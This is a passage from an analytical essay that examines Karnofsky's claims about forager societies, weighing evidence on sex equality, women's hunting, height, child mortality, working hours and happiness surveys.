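That leaves the Mara and the Agta as the best candidates for equality. Karnofsky got a similar impression from Robert Kelly's survey of foragers. Kelly argues that even the most egalitarian foragers aren't fully equal, because men, who don't bear or breastfeed children, are better placed to gain prestige by giving away highly desired food.

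In the *"Has life gotten better?" supplement*, Karnofsky says he would have preferred a newer source than the 1986 table, because he thinks social science has improved a lot since then. He searched the papers that cite the table and found nothing as systematic. The closest alternative, a 1981 work by Sanday, was harder to interpret and used a less demanding standard for equality, but didn't seem to contradict the table.

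The Tasaday are a doubtful entry in the table. They became famous in 1971 as an isolated Stone Age people in the Philippine rainforest, but in 1986, the year the table appeared, journalists reported that the story was a hoax. Later researchers mostly concluded that the Tasaday were a real group whose isolation others had exaggerated. Dropping them changes little, since five of the remaining 32 societies would still have neither restriction.

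How Hayden and colleagues turned ethnographies into scores matters more, and Karnofsky's post doesn't explain it. A newer count suggests that they may have scored at least one property too harshly. According to Karnofsky, the table lists only two societies that definitely had no taboo on women hunting. *The ecological and social context of women's hunting in small-scale societies* (Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman, 2023) found such restrictions in 12 of the 28 societies for which it had evidence. The researchers were looking for reports of women's hunting, so their sample probably leans towards permissive societies, but the gap is wide.

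Leadership is also hard to score in a band with no permanent leaders. Being barred from directing a rabbit hunt is a smaller loss than being barred from governing a country. A voice in band affairs is probably the better measure for nomads, and the societies divide 19 to 14 on it. But the table mixes nomads with peoples such as the Yokuts of California, and Karnofsky didn't separate them here as he had for violence.

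Karnofsky shaded the bad properties more darkly than the good ones because he doesn't think a considerable say in household decisions makes up for a ban on female leaders. The shading doesn't change the counts of 25 and 19, but it does affect the overall impression. Someone who cares more about daily independence than about public office could reasonably shade the table differently.

One reader objected that modern countries would look bad by the same standard. By his count, women led about 26 of 195 countries (13%), and only about 5% of the world's people lived under a female leader whose post wasn't ceremonial. He didn't think the objection was strong, since many of the other countries have had a female leader before or have laws that allow one. Hayden and colleagues scored whether a woman could lead, not whether one was leading at the time. But their worst score, "absent/taboo", might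 cover both societies that forbade women to lead and societies where no ethnographer had heard of a woman leading.

### Tracing the cheerful claims

Karnofsky initially thought the consensus was that foragers had equality between the sexes, because Wikipedia and Google gave that impression. Wikipedia's article on hunter-gatherers stated that among nearly all African foragers, women were "roughly as influential and powerful as men". When he followed the citations, he found that one of the three sources for this claim was a study of ancient graves in the Americas, and another was a newspaper article mostly about the same study.

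The remaining source, Endicott's chapter, contains a good deal of evidence against the claim. Endicott quotes the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's statement that a Mbuti woman "is in no way the social inferior of a man", and also his remark that among the Mbuti "a certain amount of wife-beating is considered good", with the wife expected to fight back. Endicott reports that some Aboriginal Australian men threatened women with gang rape to keep them away from secret ceremonies. Among the Ache of Paraguay, both sexes took part in band decisions, but some men had more personal power than any woman.

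Karnofsky found a paper about Neanderthals through a Google search. The paper reports no sign that Neanderthals in Eurasia ate plants or small game, and argues that the women must have hunted large animals with the men, since otherwise they would have had little to do. This is very weak evidence of equality.

The audit shows that popular sources overstated their case in 2021. It is much weaker evidence about whether the case is wrong, because an encyclopedia article and one page of search results are a poor sample of what anthropologists know. Endicott had lived with the Batek, who don't appear in the 1986 table.

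### Did women hunt?

The graves that Wikipedia cited are part of a larger debate about who hunted. In 2020 the archaeologist Randall Haas and colleagues described a 9,000-year-old grave at Wilamaya Patjxa in the Peruvian Andes, which held a woman aged 17 to 19 with stone spear points, scrapers and a knife. They then reviewed the remains of 429 people from 107 sites across the Americas. Science News Explores' *This prehistoric woman from Peru hunted big game* reports that eleven women and sixteen men were buried with big-game hunting tools, from which the team estimated that women made up 30% to 50% of big-game hunters.

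Eleven out of 27 is 41%, but with so few graves the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. The more serious doubt is whether all eleven were hunters. Hoffman and colleagues point out that one site's females were infants, and that a young woman's tools could have been a marriage payment. Kelly, counting only the clear cases, put the share of women at about 10%. The evidence that the Peruvian woman was a hunter has held up well. *Lithic usewear confirms the function of Wilamaya Patjxa projectile points* (2023) describes wear from both throwing and cutting on the points, so somebody had hunted with them, though mourners could have given her a man's tools.

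*The Myth of Man the Hunter* (Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues, 2023), a later study, looked at recent foragers. It started with 391 societies from an online database and found explicit information about hunting for 63. Documents described women hunting in 50 of those, or 79%. Of the 45 with information on the size of the prey, 17 had women who hunted large game. Newspapers gave the 79% figure a lot of attention because an earlier estimate had found women hunting in only 13 of 179 societies, about 7%.

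Venkataraman and colleagues, a group of fifteen that includes Kelly, went back to the same ethnographies. They found that 22 of the 63 societies weren't in the database, and that Anderson's team had counted women as hunters in 18 of those 22. Anderson's team had also left out 18 societies that were in the database and had good descriptions of hunting, with no report of women doing it. Adding just those would lower the 79% to 62%. The team had counted the !Kung twice, under different names, as a people whose women hunt, although one of the best-known ethnographers of the !Kung wrote that women never take part.

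The critics also scored how often women hunted, not just whether they ever did. Of the 50 positive cases, eight had either no evidence that women hunted or evidence that they didn't, and in eight more women hunted only rarely. Women hunted large game at least sometimes in 9 of the 63 societies, though two of those nine entries describe the same people. In *Correction* (Anderson, Chilczuk and colleagues, 2024), the original team added page numbers and more detail on their methods, and defended counting some small-scale farmers as foragers.

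Even the critics found that women hunted sometimes or frequently in 35 of the 63 societies, mostly for smaller animals. They warn that the sample is too skewed to represent foragers in general, but women clearly hunted in more than a few isolated cases. They also hunted differently from men. In Hoffman and colleagues' survey, women usually hunted in groups and near camp, often with dogs. They hunted big game alone in only two societies, and in both they had guns.

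Two teams read much the same sources and disagreed, for ten of the 63 societies, about whether there was any evidence that women hunted. This is a reason for caution about the 1986 table too, because a woman's "voice" in her band's affairs is much harder to score than whether she killed an animal.

### Hunting and power

How much women hunt is a poor guide to how much power they have, whichever figures are right. Mbuti women often take part in net hunts, yet Hayden and colleagues recorded that the Mbuti excluded women from rituals and allowed no female leaders. !Kung women hardly hunt, but their society is one of the six best for women in Hayden's table. They track animals and sometimes lead the men to them, but the men carry the weapons and people regard the men as being in control. Batek women were at no disadvantage by Endicott's account, yet they caught only 2% by weight of the animals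 taken without blowpipes and none of those taken with them.

In Sapiens' *Dismantling the “Man the Hunter” Myth*, Sarah Lacy and Cara Ocobock make the much bolder claim that men and women had no separate roles until farming began, and that the world before it "was not a utopia, but it was not a patriarchy." Their evidence includes similar injuries and tooth wear in male and female Neanderthals. This suggests the sexes did similar work, but women can do the same work as men and still have no say in what the group does. Lacy and Ocobock are more convincing when they warn that recent foragers have had patriarchal neighbours, and that ethnographers brought their own prejudices to the field. Both would make the past look less equal than it was.

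Kelly's point about prestige is the best reason to care about hunting. If meat is what people want most, whoever gives it away gains influence. So it matters who brings in the large animals and controls how they are shared, and a woman who occasionally kills a lizard gains very little influence.

### Who lives with whom

Where a couple lives affects a woman's daily life more directly. If she has to join her husband's family, she may have nobody nearby to take her side. Mark Dyble and colleagues studied this among the Agta of the Philippines and the Mbendjele of Congo, interviewing hundreds of people about their relatives and their moves between camps. Pacific Standard's *Sexual Equality and Cooperation, Hunter-Gatherer Style* reports that, on average, a person was related by blood to about a quarter of the others in the community and by marriage to another quarter. The other half were distant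 relatives or unrelated.

This was puzzling, because people generally like to live near close family. In *Sex equality can explain the unique social structure of hunter-gatherer bands* (2015), Dyble's team offered an explanation based on a computer model. Simulated people fill an empty camp with their parents, siblings and children. If only the men choose, brothers stay together and the camp fills with one family. If husbands and wives have equal influence, each couple brings in relatives from both sides, those relatives bring in theirs, and camp members end up only distantly related on average. Dyble said in the university's announcement, *Unique social structure of hunter-gatherers explained* (2015), that when everyone tries to live with as many relatives as possible, "no-one ends up living with many kin at all."

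The model matched the real camps when both sexes had a say. Karnofsky found the study through a newspaper headline saying that early men and women were equal, and called the study "essentially zero evidence of anything". He is right as far as the headline's claim goes, because the study covers only two societies, one of them the most equal in the 1986 table, and other causes could also produce camps of weakly related people.

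But "zero" is too harsh, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on the model. A later study of 271 Agta adults, *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, put the average relatedness between campmates at 0.074, on a scale where siblings score 0.5 and first cousins 0.125. Women had about as much family around them as men did, which supports the claim that they could find allies or leave. They seem to have kept this equality after they stopped hunting. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2016 report that no Agta woman under 45 had ever hunted, and Dyble told them he had never seen one hunt.

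Dyble's team found a different pattern among the Paranan, a farming people, who live with about twice as many of the husband's relatives as the wife's. Some of the disagreement about foragers may come from confusing this comparison, between foragers and farmers, with Karnofsky's, between foragers and people in rich countries today. Women could have been freer in bands than in the farming villages that followed and still have had far fewer rights than women in rich countries have now.

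Research on equality in general points the same way. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) describes cross-cultural studies in which recent foragers are more egalitarian than farmers, despite exceptions such as the slave-keeping foragers of the north-west coast. Hoffman and colleagues also found that women's hunting was very rare outside foraging societies, and suggest that this might reflect greater inequality between the sexes in more complex societies, though their data covered only a handful of farming and herding peoples. This evidence makes Karnofsky's guess that discrimination grew worse with farming reasonable, but it all comes from recent farmers, who may have treated women quite differently from the first farmers.

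## Hunger, early death, leisure and happiness

Average adult height is a rough guide to how well a people fed its children, because children who eat badly or are often ill grow less. It is also easier to establish than how much say women had in their bands, which anthropologists can argue about for decades. Karnofsky likes height as a measure because it doesn't depend on culture and archaeologists can estimate it from bones. He gives little weight to calorie figures, since active people need more food.

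Robert Kelly's survey of foragers gives average heights for seven societies. In six, the average man is under 5'3" (160 cm), and in six, the average woman is under 5'0" (152 cm). The American averages are 5'9" for men and 5'3.5" for women. Many of these foragers were also thin. Karnofsky calculated that the average woman among the !Kung and the Anbarra of Australia would count as underweight by modern standards. Most of the other averages were at the low end of normal.

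The other estimates he found are mostly a little higher:

| Men | Average height |
|---|---|
| Recent foragers, six of Kelly's seven societies | Under 160 cm |
| Recent foragers, median of another collection | 165 cm |
| First modern humans in Europe, over 40,000 years ago | 174 cm |
| Europe shortly before farming | 164 cm |
| Europe in the Bronze Age | 167 cm |
| Europe, later centuries before industry | 164–169 cm |
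| Europe after the growth of the twentieth century | 170–180 cm |
| United States today | 175 cm |

Karnofsky describes heights before farming as short by modern standards. Most of these figures support that, but the first modern Europeans, who lived entirely by hunting and gathering, were about as tall as American men are now. That estimate comes from very few skeletons. If it is right, Europeans became about 10 cm shorter while they were still foragers, so farming can't have caused that decline.

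Height also depends on ancestry and climate. The foragers of the Congo rainforest, for example, are short partly for genetic reasons, so comparing foragers from hot countries with Americans exaggerates the effect of food. Following one population over time would be better, but that is hard even in Europe, where migrants replaced much of the population between the time of the last foragers and the Bronze Age. Height therefore supports Karnofsky's view that many foragers were poorly nourished as children, but it doesn't show how poorly.

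There is very little support for the claim that hunter-gatherers are well-fed. Wikipedia stated that they are "mostly well-fed" and cited an entire textbook, but the only relevant passage Karnofsky could find in it was a sentence that mentioned "numerous studies" without citing any.

### Children who died

The data on childhood deaths need less interpretation. Averaging the societies in Kelly's survey, Karnofsky found that about 20% of children died before their first birthday and 35% before age 15. Volk and Atkinson's 2012 figures, which Our World in Data uses, are 26.8% and 48.8%, also for recent foragers. At those rates, a mother of five could expect about two of her children to die before 15. No country today loses more than 15% of its children before age 15, and rich countries lose less than 1%.

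Most deaths probably had ordinary causes. *Evidence for an emotional adaptive function of dreams*, a study of two African foraging peoples, cites a count of 669 deaths at all ages among the Aka of the Central African Republic. Infections and parasites caused 22% of them and diarrhoea another 21%. Violence accounts for only a few per cent of forager deaths in the best estimates.

In a 2007 paper that Karnofsky relies on, the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated how many more years a forager could expect to live at each age. The results closely resembled those for Sweden in the 1750s. In both populations, life expectancy at birth was around 35. The deaths of so many children pull this average down, so it doesn't mean that people usually died at 35. But adults also had worse prospects than they do today. A ten-year-old in Sweden can now expect to live far longer than one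 could before 1800.

### Before and after farming

Sweden in the 1750s was a farming country, so the comparison suggests that thousands of years of farming had done little to improve survival. That fits the flat child mortality and height figures on which Karnofsky bases his view that farming brought no early gain.

However, the figures hardly cover the first farmers. The child mortality data Karnofsky uses for farming societies start around 400 BCE, and the main height series starts around the year 0, thousands of years after farming began. Health could have fallen sharply and then recovered, or risen and then fallen back, and neither change would appear in the data. Even for ancient Rome, historians can say little more than that life expectancy was between 20 and 30, and they disagree about whether Romans grew taller or were shorter than the Italians before and after them.

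The disputed estimates from skeletons differ greatly from the figures for living foragers. They put life expectancy at 15 to 20 years in the Palaeolithic, rising to about 25 with early farming. If they are right, farming added several years to the average life, a large benefit to weigh against its harms, and the case for steady progress would be much stronger.

Gurven and Kaplan doubt these estimates because they imply that by age 45, the people in the skeletal samples died at more than seven times the rate of recent foragers. That gap is bigger than the one between foragers and captive chimpanzees. Prehistoric people can't have been very different genetically from recent foragers, so Gurven and Kaplan conclude that the samples or the methods of estimating age must be flawed. Frequent war might explain one or two of the cemeteries, but they think it's unlikely to explain the long-term pattern.

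A 1977 paper by Lovejoy and colleagues contains a possible reply. Nearly all recent foragers have been in contact with outsiders and caught new diseases from them. If those diseases killed the weaker children, the surviving adults would be unusually hardy, and estimates based on them would overstate how healthy prehistoric adults were. Karnofsky couldn't find the study behind this suggestion. He also checked the papers that Gurven and Kaplan cite for the rise after farming, and they seemed to cover only people who lived well before it.

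A sevenfold difference in death rates is probably an error. But Gurven and Kaplan's objection is mainly about older adults, so we can't use it to work out how many prehistoric children died. Infants' bones decay easily, so counts based on cemeteries may miss some infant deaths.

Foragers probably had less obesity and fewer of the conditions that follow from it. Karnofsky accepts this but is less sure about cancer and heart disease. He distrusts reports that someone lived with a people for years and saw no cases, since the groups are small and diagnosis is difficult. In any case, he would rather have the diseases that kill fewer people early. That is a reasonable rule for comparing whole populations, and it clearly favors the modern diseases. But people may not have to accept those diseases to have modern medicine, and someone could sensibly copy a forager's diet while still using antibiotics.

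### How long foragers worked

At a conference in 1966, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers the "original affluent society". He argued that they wanted few possessions and could get what they wanted with a few hours of work a day, which left them more leisure than most people in industrial countries have. His best-known evidence was Richard Lee's study of the !Kung, who appeared to work only 12 to 19 hours a week.

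Lee had counted only the time people spent in the bush finding and collecting food. He left out cracking nuts, butchering, cooking, making tools, fetching water and firewood, cleaning and looking after children. According to the passage from Kelly that Karnofsky quotes, adding these brings the !Kung to well over 40 hours a week. The Ache of Paraguay worked nearly 70. One of Sahlins's Australian data sets was weaker still, because it came from an experiment lasting a few days in which nine adults without dependants foraged, apparently without much enthusiasm.

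In 1996 Ross Sackett analysed 102 studies of how people spend their time and 207 of how much energy they use. He found that adults worked about 6.5 hours a day in foraging and small-scale gardening societies, and 8.8 in agricultural and industrial ones. In Nautilus' *A Viral Twitter Thread Reawakens the Dark History of Anthropology*, the anthropologist Dorsa Amir cites a 2019 study by Bhui, Chudek and Henrich that puts the working week in non-industrial societies at 46 to 54 hours.

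These findings conflict less than they seem to. If Sackett's figures apply to all seven days, his 6.5 hours comes to 45.5 hours a week, close to the bottom of the 2019 range, and his 8.8 hours comes to about 62. A modern employee's 40-hour week isn't comparable to these totals because, like Lee's count, it leaves out cooking, shopping and child care. So Sahlins was wrong about the very short hours, but he may have been right that foragers worked less than the people who came after them.

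Neither study settles how foragers compare with people in rich countries now. Sackett's averages combine foragers with gardeners, and factory workers with peasants, while the 2019 range covers several kinds of non-industrial society. Karnofsky adds that work is hard to distinguish from leisure. An alien might mistake much office work for pleasant socialising, and an anthropologist could make the same mistake about a campfire conversation.

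### The Hadza survey

Karnofsky originally wrote that he had found no systematic data on happiness among foragers. A reader then sent him *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2020), which compares Poles with the Hadza of Tanzania. The researchers first asked 96 Hadza and 124 Poles how they had felt during the past week, on a scale from 1 (sad) to 3 (happy). The Hadza averaged 2.91 and the Poles 2.18. The following year, the researchers put four standard questions about happiness to 145 Hadza from nine camps and 156 people from a Polish provincial town. The Hadza averaged 5.83 out of 7, and the Poles scored about 1.3 points lower after adjusting for age and sex.

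The Hadza average was also higher than the averages from 12 other countries where researchers had asked the same questions. It was far above Russia's 4.02 but close to Mexico's 5.68 and the United States' 5.62. The country samples mostly came from single cities and were taken over nearly 20 years.

Karnofsky thought the study well done, but in *Hunter-gatherer happiness* he gave four reasons to doubt that its result would last. It was a single study of a single society, and striking findings tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. The Hadza might have understood the questions differently from the Poles, or had a different idea of what a visiting researcher expected. People in richer countries usually report being happier, and he knew of no very plausible reason why foragers, with their worse health and nutrition, should be an exception. Finally, a score of 5.83 out of 7 seemed too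 high to him.

The last reason is the weakest, since ordinary Americans scored only 0.21 points lower. His worry about the questions is more serious. Frackowiak and colleagues found that the four questions didn't work in quite the same way in both groups. They could compare the groups only after letting one question have a different weight in each country and another a different baseline. They also recruited people by asking participants to suggest others, which can produce a sample of friends. They usually ask a question twice when they doubt that a Hadza participant has understood it, but this time they saw no need.

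Karnofsky thought forager happiness could become a hugely important area of research if dozens of such surveys, using different methods in different societies, kept finding that foragers were happier. He suggested recruiting people in modern societies to try parts of the forager way of life and seeing whether they became happier.

### Later surveys

The largest survey since then covers many societies but provides little information about foragers. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues asked 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 6.8, although people at most sites had an estimated income of under $1,000 a year. Four sites averaged more than 8, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

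This weakens Karnofsky's argument from income. The link between national wealth and happiness comes largely from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder between the worst and best possible. Galbraith and colleagues asked about satisfaction instead, as the World Values Survey does, and in that survey's latest round satisfaction had no significant relationship with national income. In the same countries, answers to the satisfaction question were also about one point higher than answers to the ladder question. Subtracting a point from 6.8 gives 5.8, which is still slightly higher than the score of any country in Gallup's 2022 results with an income per head under $4,500.

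The team did less to establish whether people understood the question. Sites where interviewers used a visual aid scored about the same as the others (6.7 against 6.8). Sites where interviewers gave examples of a satisfying or unsatisfying life averaged 5.8, against 7.1 elsewhere. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but only four sites used examples, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

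The people surveyed were mostly farmers, herders and fishers, and none of the 19 groups is listed as a hunter-gatherer society. The researchers also chose only villages with more than 20 households, which rules out a typical nomadic band. The results show that people can be satisfied with very little money, but many of those surveyed live much as farmers did after the Neolithic Revolution. If anything, the survey is evidence against the idea that giving up foraging made people miserable.

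Two better samples of people with a recent foraging past come from the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo. *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations* (Gurven, Buoro and colleagues, 2024) reports average satisfaction of 3.8 out of 5 for 223 Baka and 3.2 for 110 Punan, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good". Both averages fall between fair and good, well short of a paradise. *Happy just because* (Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues, 2021), which used the same interviews, describes most people as moderately happy.

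| Survey | People | How they live | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frackowiak and colleagues | 145 Hadza | Foraging, in or near temporary camps | 5.83 out of 7 |
| Gurven and colleagues | 223 Baka | Mostly settled; farm and forage | 3.8 out of 5 |
| Gurven and colleagues | 110 Punan | No longer nomadic; long forest trips and some paid work | 3.2 out of 5 |
| Galbraith and colleagues | 2,966 people at 19 sites | Mostly farming, herding and fishing | 6.8 out of 10 |

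These surveys include at most 478 foragers, and most of the Baka and Punan no longer live as their grandparents did. Amir reports in Nautilus that only about 15% of the Hadza still rely on hunting and gathering, though a survey taken around the camps probably included a higher share of those who do.

One result from the Baka fits the Eden hypothesis. Their satisfaction was highest, at 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, in the season when they go to forest camps to hunt and collect honey, and lowest, at 2.06, in the season when they clear fields. But food is scarce and work is heaviest in the clearing season, so the difference could reflect hunger and tiredness more than any attachment to the old way of life. The sample was also small, with only 46 people interviewed in the clearing season.

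The same interviews support Karnofsky's suspicion that the question may be foreign. Reyes-García and colleagues asked people to explain their scores, and in 41% of cases they got no explanation. Some people laughed or stayed silent, and a few said they had never been asked such a thing or thought about it. People were much more willing to explain a bad score than a good one. Those who gave specific reasons often mentioned their health, which accounted for 63% of the explanations among the Punan.

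Gurven's team found that health mattered to mood as well. They asked 1,872 Tsimane', who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon, 16 questions about symptoms of depression. Depression scores generally rose with age, but the number of illnesses a doctor had diagnosed explained more of the variation than age did. Depressed people also tended to report recent deaths, quarrels with relatives and food shortages. In *Is 'U-shaped happiness' universal?* (Fernandez 2024), Gurven explains that people in such societies need a healthy body to make a living, and that their well-being often depends on how much they can do for others. These findings support Karnofsky's decision to give health so much weight. They also make it hard to believe that depression is purely a disease of modern life, although the Tsimane' aren't foragers and the study doesn't compare them with people in rich countries.

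Gurven and colleagues also asked older Tsimane' about the past, and about 74% of the 397 people over 55 who answered said that old people's lives are better now than they were long ago. Few of them can have known that past first-hand, though they are closer to it than the writers who idealize it.

One possible reason for forager happiness, which Karnofsky found lacking, is equality. In large hierarchical societies, people of low status tend to be more stressed. Fedurek and colleagues, in *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* (2023), found no such pattern among Hadza men, whether ranked by popularity or by reputation as hunters. That suggests low status does less harm there, though it doesn't show that Hadza men have little stress overall.

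The newest study, *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness* (Basilico 2026), used the languages people speak, rather than a survey of foragers, to estimate how much of each country's population descends from societies that lived mainly by gathering. Countries with more such ancestry were happier, even after Basilico allowed for income. But the average share was only 0.048%, and the highest was 1.26%, or about one person in 80. By his main estimate, a share of one in 80 would raise national happiness by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the typical variation between countries. It is much more likely that the few countries with more of this ancestry are happy for some other reason, and Basilico warns against reading the link as cause and effect.

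Most of the dozens of forager surveys Karnofsky called for still haven't been done. His claim that we should expect poor people to be less happy looks weaker than it did in 2021, but the very high Hadza happiness score is still the only one like it among foragers, and the Baka and Punan didn't clearly match it.

Better surveys could still question only the living. Parents' grief affects the scores, but the surveys leave out the children who died, who make up between a third and a half of everyone born among foragers. The scores also don't account for the survivors' shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth in foraging societies was about 35 years, less than half that of rich countries today. Even if the Hadza are slightly happier than Americans day to day, only a very large difference in happiness would make up for losing more than half of a life.
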